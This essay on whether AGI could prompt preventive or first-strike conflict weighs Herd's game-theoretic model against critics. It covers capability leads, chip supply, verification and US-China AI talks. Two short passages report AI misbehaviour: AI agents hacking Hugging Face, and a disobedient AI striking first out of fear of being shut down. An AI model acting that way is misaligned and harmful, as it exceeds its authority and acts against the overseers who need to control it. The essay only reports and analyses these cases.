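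Recent hacking by AI systems is mainly evidence that they can break into computers connected to the internet. Rendall and colleagues cite reports by OpenAI and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Well-protected nuclear command systems would be harder to hack because they would not be connected to the internet.

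### If attacking works, why did nobody do it earlier?

One of Herd's readers objected that if a later owner can win by attacking, the first owner could have stopped all rivals by the same means. Conversely, if it is too hard to stop new AIs from appearing, even a successful attacker might lose to one of them.

Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be very difficult, so the first owners might put it off until it had become bloodier.

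His premises are also consistent if attacks become more reliable over time. Suppose victory is worth 100, peace is worth 40 and any surviving rival ruins the attacker. With one rival and an s of 0.3, a strike is worth 30, so the first owner does not attack. If s later rises to 0.9, a strike against four rivals is worth 66, and all five owners have a reason to attack. Herd's argument therefore requires attack to improve faster than defence while AGI spreads. He offers hidden factories as a reason to expect this, but rivals would be using their own AGIs to improve their defences during the same period.

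### How far ahead would an attacker need to be?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether there is a single level of AI capability that defeats everyone below it. An AI at level 30 might be able to overpower rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. If so, owners of roughly equal AIs cannot win by striking, and the danger depends mainly on whether one of them can get far enough ahead.

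They give several reasons why this may be difficult. If each further gain takes more computing power and data than the last, followers will catch up more easily than leaders pull ahead. Followers can also train their own systems on a leading model's answers, which is called distillation, or steal the model. On a five-level scale of computer security, the top level can withstand a state's highest-priority operations. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about level two or three and thought that reaching level four or five in a few months would be very hard.

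They accept that recursive self-improvement could let the leader pull away, though it might soon slow down. A leader could also hide its best system, as Herd's attacker does, and rivals cannot easily copy or steal a system they don't know about.

Even a large lead in software might take time to become a military advantage. Fearon points out that factories still have to build a brilliantly designed weapon, and armed forces then have to learn to use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's work on earlier technologies such as electricity, which suggests that AI is unlikely to bring quick military dominance. Herd answers part of this objection with the possibility that robot factories could build more factories. The attacker would then need robots as well as an AGI, and would have to keep a much larger operation secret.

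### Companies, governments and the number of players

A company that builds an AGI is subject to a government with police and an army. Unless the AGI is strong enough to resist that government, the company cannot keep what it wins without the government's consent. In the example with four rivals, a strike was worth 66. If the company's own government had an independent 50% chance of stopping the attempt, the strike would be worth 33, which is less than the 40 from peace.

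But the government might want the victory for itself. Patell and Guest note that the American government has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts for military uses of AI, and could become more involved with such companies. Foreign governments may also assume the ties are closer than they are. When DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power, though DeepMind belonged to a private company.

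Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control an AGI built by an American company. They would then have several American players to worry about. Four companies that answer to one government count as one player in a decision to go to war, but as four if each could order a secret build-up without the government noticing.

An AGI might also become a player itself. Herd assumes that the systems obey their owners. But Rendall and colleagues warn that people and a disobedient AI could each fear being attacked or shut down by the other, and that both might want to strike first even though they preferred to cooperate, as in Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

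The number of players able to strike can also differ from the number able to retaliate. North Korea has about 2% of China's population, but Fearon thinks its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Suppose only two states have an AGI, but an attacker must disarm all eight other nuclear powers. With an s of 0.8 and victory worth 100, a strike is worth 80 against one rival and about 17 against eight.

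The seven nuclear powers without an AGI raise the risk of retaliation, and none of them could win by striking. But some might be the attacker's allies and would not retaliate.

### Is the number of players growing?

Copying, distillation and theft all help new players catch up. In another paper from the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect that when one major power reaches an important stage in AI, the others will soon follow.

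But a secret build-up takes more than a copied model, because its new owner also needs chips to run it on a large scale and improve it. In a fourth paper, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote that a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands were behind most advanced AI chips in 2025, though he thought China might come to produce more. As long as making these chips takes huge investments, few players will be able to do it unnoticed, and the countries that control the supply can slow down newcomers.

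Harmful uses may spread faster than the best models do. Brundage points out that a model can be good enough to help design a pathogen or a crippling cyberattack without being among the best. A terrorist group with such a model could start a disaster but could not defeat every state and rule afterwards. The evidence for Herd's assumption that the number of players grows ("N increasing") is therefore stronger for players who can do great damage than for players who can win.

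### What the players can see

Large data centres are hard to hide, so governments can estimate how much computing power their rivals have. Brundage gives three reasons why even an exact figure would not be enough to determine what a rival can do. One country may secretly control a data centre in another, the same chips can serve many purposes, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. Inspectors could try to account for how a country uses nearly all its chips. If a country had a million advanced chips and inspectors could account for 95% of them, the other 50,000 might be training a secret system.

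Capability is even harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues note that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles and that tests of it are imprecise, so two sides could each go to war expecting to win. One side might not know that the other had already broken into its systems.

Vaynman and Volpe say that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military uses look alike, so a state can pass off one as the other, and inspections thorough enough to tell them apart could expose military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisable, for instance by requiring it to run on distinct hardware. This might help with drones and other ordinary weapons, but it would do little to reveal a secret build-up, because whoever was hiding it would have no reason to label it.

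Poor visibility does not always favour attack, as the experiment with hidden rockets by Abbink and colleagues showed.

### Do the players keep dealing with one another?

The American and Chinese governments certainly communicate about AI. Their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September, when they agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a direct channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes accounts from the White House and China's State Council, which are nearly the same except that the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. Both describe the talks as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next round due by November.

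US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the talks to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep humans in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected a meeting between the two presidents in Shenzhen later that month to advance the talks, and that a fourth meeting was likely in December. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

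These contacts make it harder to describe the present relationship as a one-shot game. They help most if both sides prefer peace to victory, since a government that can quickly explain an accident may stop the other from mistaking the accident for an attack. Patell and Guest add that regular talks let each side check whether the other believes its reassurances and whether the other's intentions seem to be changing. But private assurances require no sacrifice, so a government that planned to strike would give them too.

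A direct channel also takes time to use, and Brundage worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other and escalate before people understand what is happening. He thinks existing hotlines may be too slow for this unless governments prepare in advance. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis, while the American and Chinese governments have at least agreed on a channel before a comparable crisis over AI.

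Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would help. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself makes accidents and attacks more likely. A shorter race would give fearful governments less time to misjudge each other, but also less time to agree on how to avoid doing so. Competition also gives developers reasons to keep secrets, so a race might become faster without becoming more open.

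### Acting on a belief

A state might attack because it expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage, even if no such advantage is possible. This preventive attack could involve missile strikes on data centres, cyberattacks, sabotage or the assassination of researchers. The attacker may not expect to win anything like W and may only want to keep its current position.

Mistaken beliefs about technology can also make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose a state gets 10 from peace, 0 if its rival attacks first, and 2 if it attacks first itself, because the rival still retaliates. It should hold off as long as it thinks the chance of a rival attack is below 80%. Now suppose the weapons are the same, but the state wrongly believes that AI has made retaliation so weak that attacking first would be worth 8. Given that belief, it should hold off only if it thinks the chance of a rival attack is below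 20%.

Brundage thinks a government might feel an overwhelming need to strike first, even on incomplete information, if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. During the Cold War, the superpowers had years to develop ideas about deterrence and ways of reassuring each other, but he thinks the situation with AI could change within weeks or months.

Mueller is more sceptical. Before leaders attack, they have to feel threatened and conclude that force is a good way to deal with the threat, and he sees no obvious reason why deterrence should fail more often over AI than over other disputes. China might prefer to let American companies go first and then copy their work, in which case attacking them would be counterproductive. He worries more about small or deniable attacks, which seem less risky but can escalate.

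Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed deterrence by sabotage, among those who consider preventive conflict most likely, and a RAND group led by Zachary Burdette among those who consider it least likely. Rendall and colleagues see reasons on both sides. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war to stop research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

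Adding players has mixed effects here too. A state that attacked one of two leading projects might restore the balance, but if there were five, it would have to disable all its rivals or see another take the lead. But each new project would also give fearful states another reason to act.

Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, because rivals respond to their expectations as much as to the facts. He admits that governments have limited influence over such claims, because AI companies attract investors by promising dramatic results.

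Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if AI improves its odds of success. He thinks it is more likely that two states already in an intense crisis would each start to fear that the other is about to attack. Taiwan is an obvious place for such a crisis, because China claims the island and Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.
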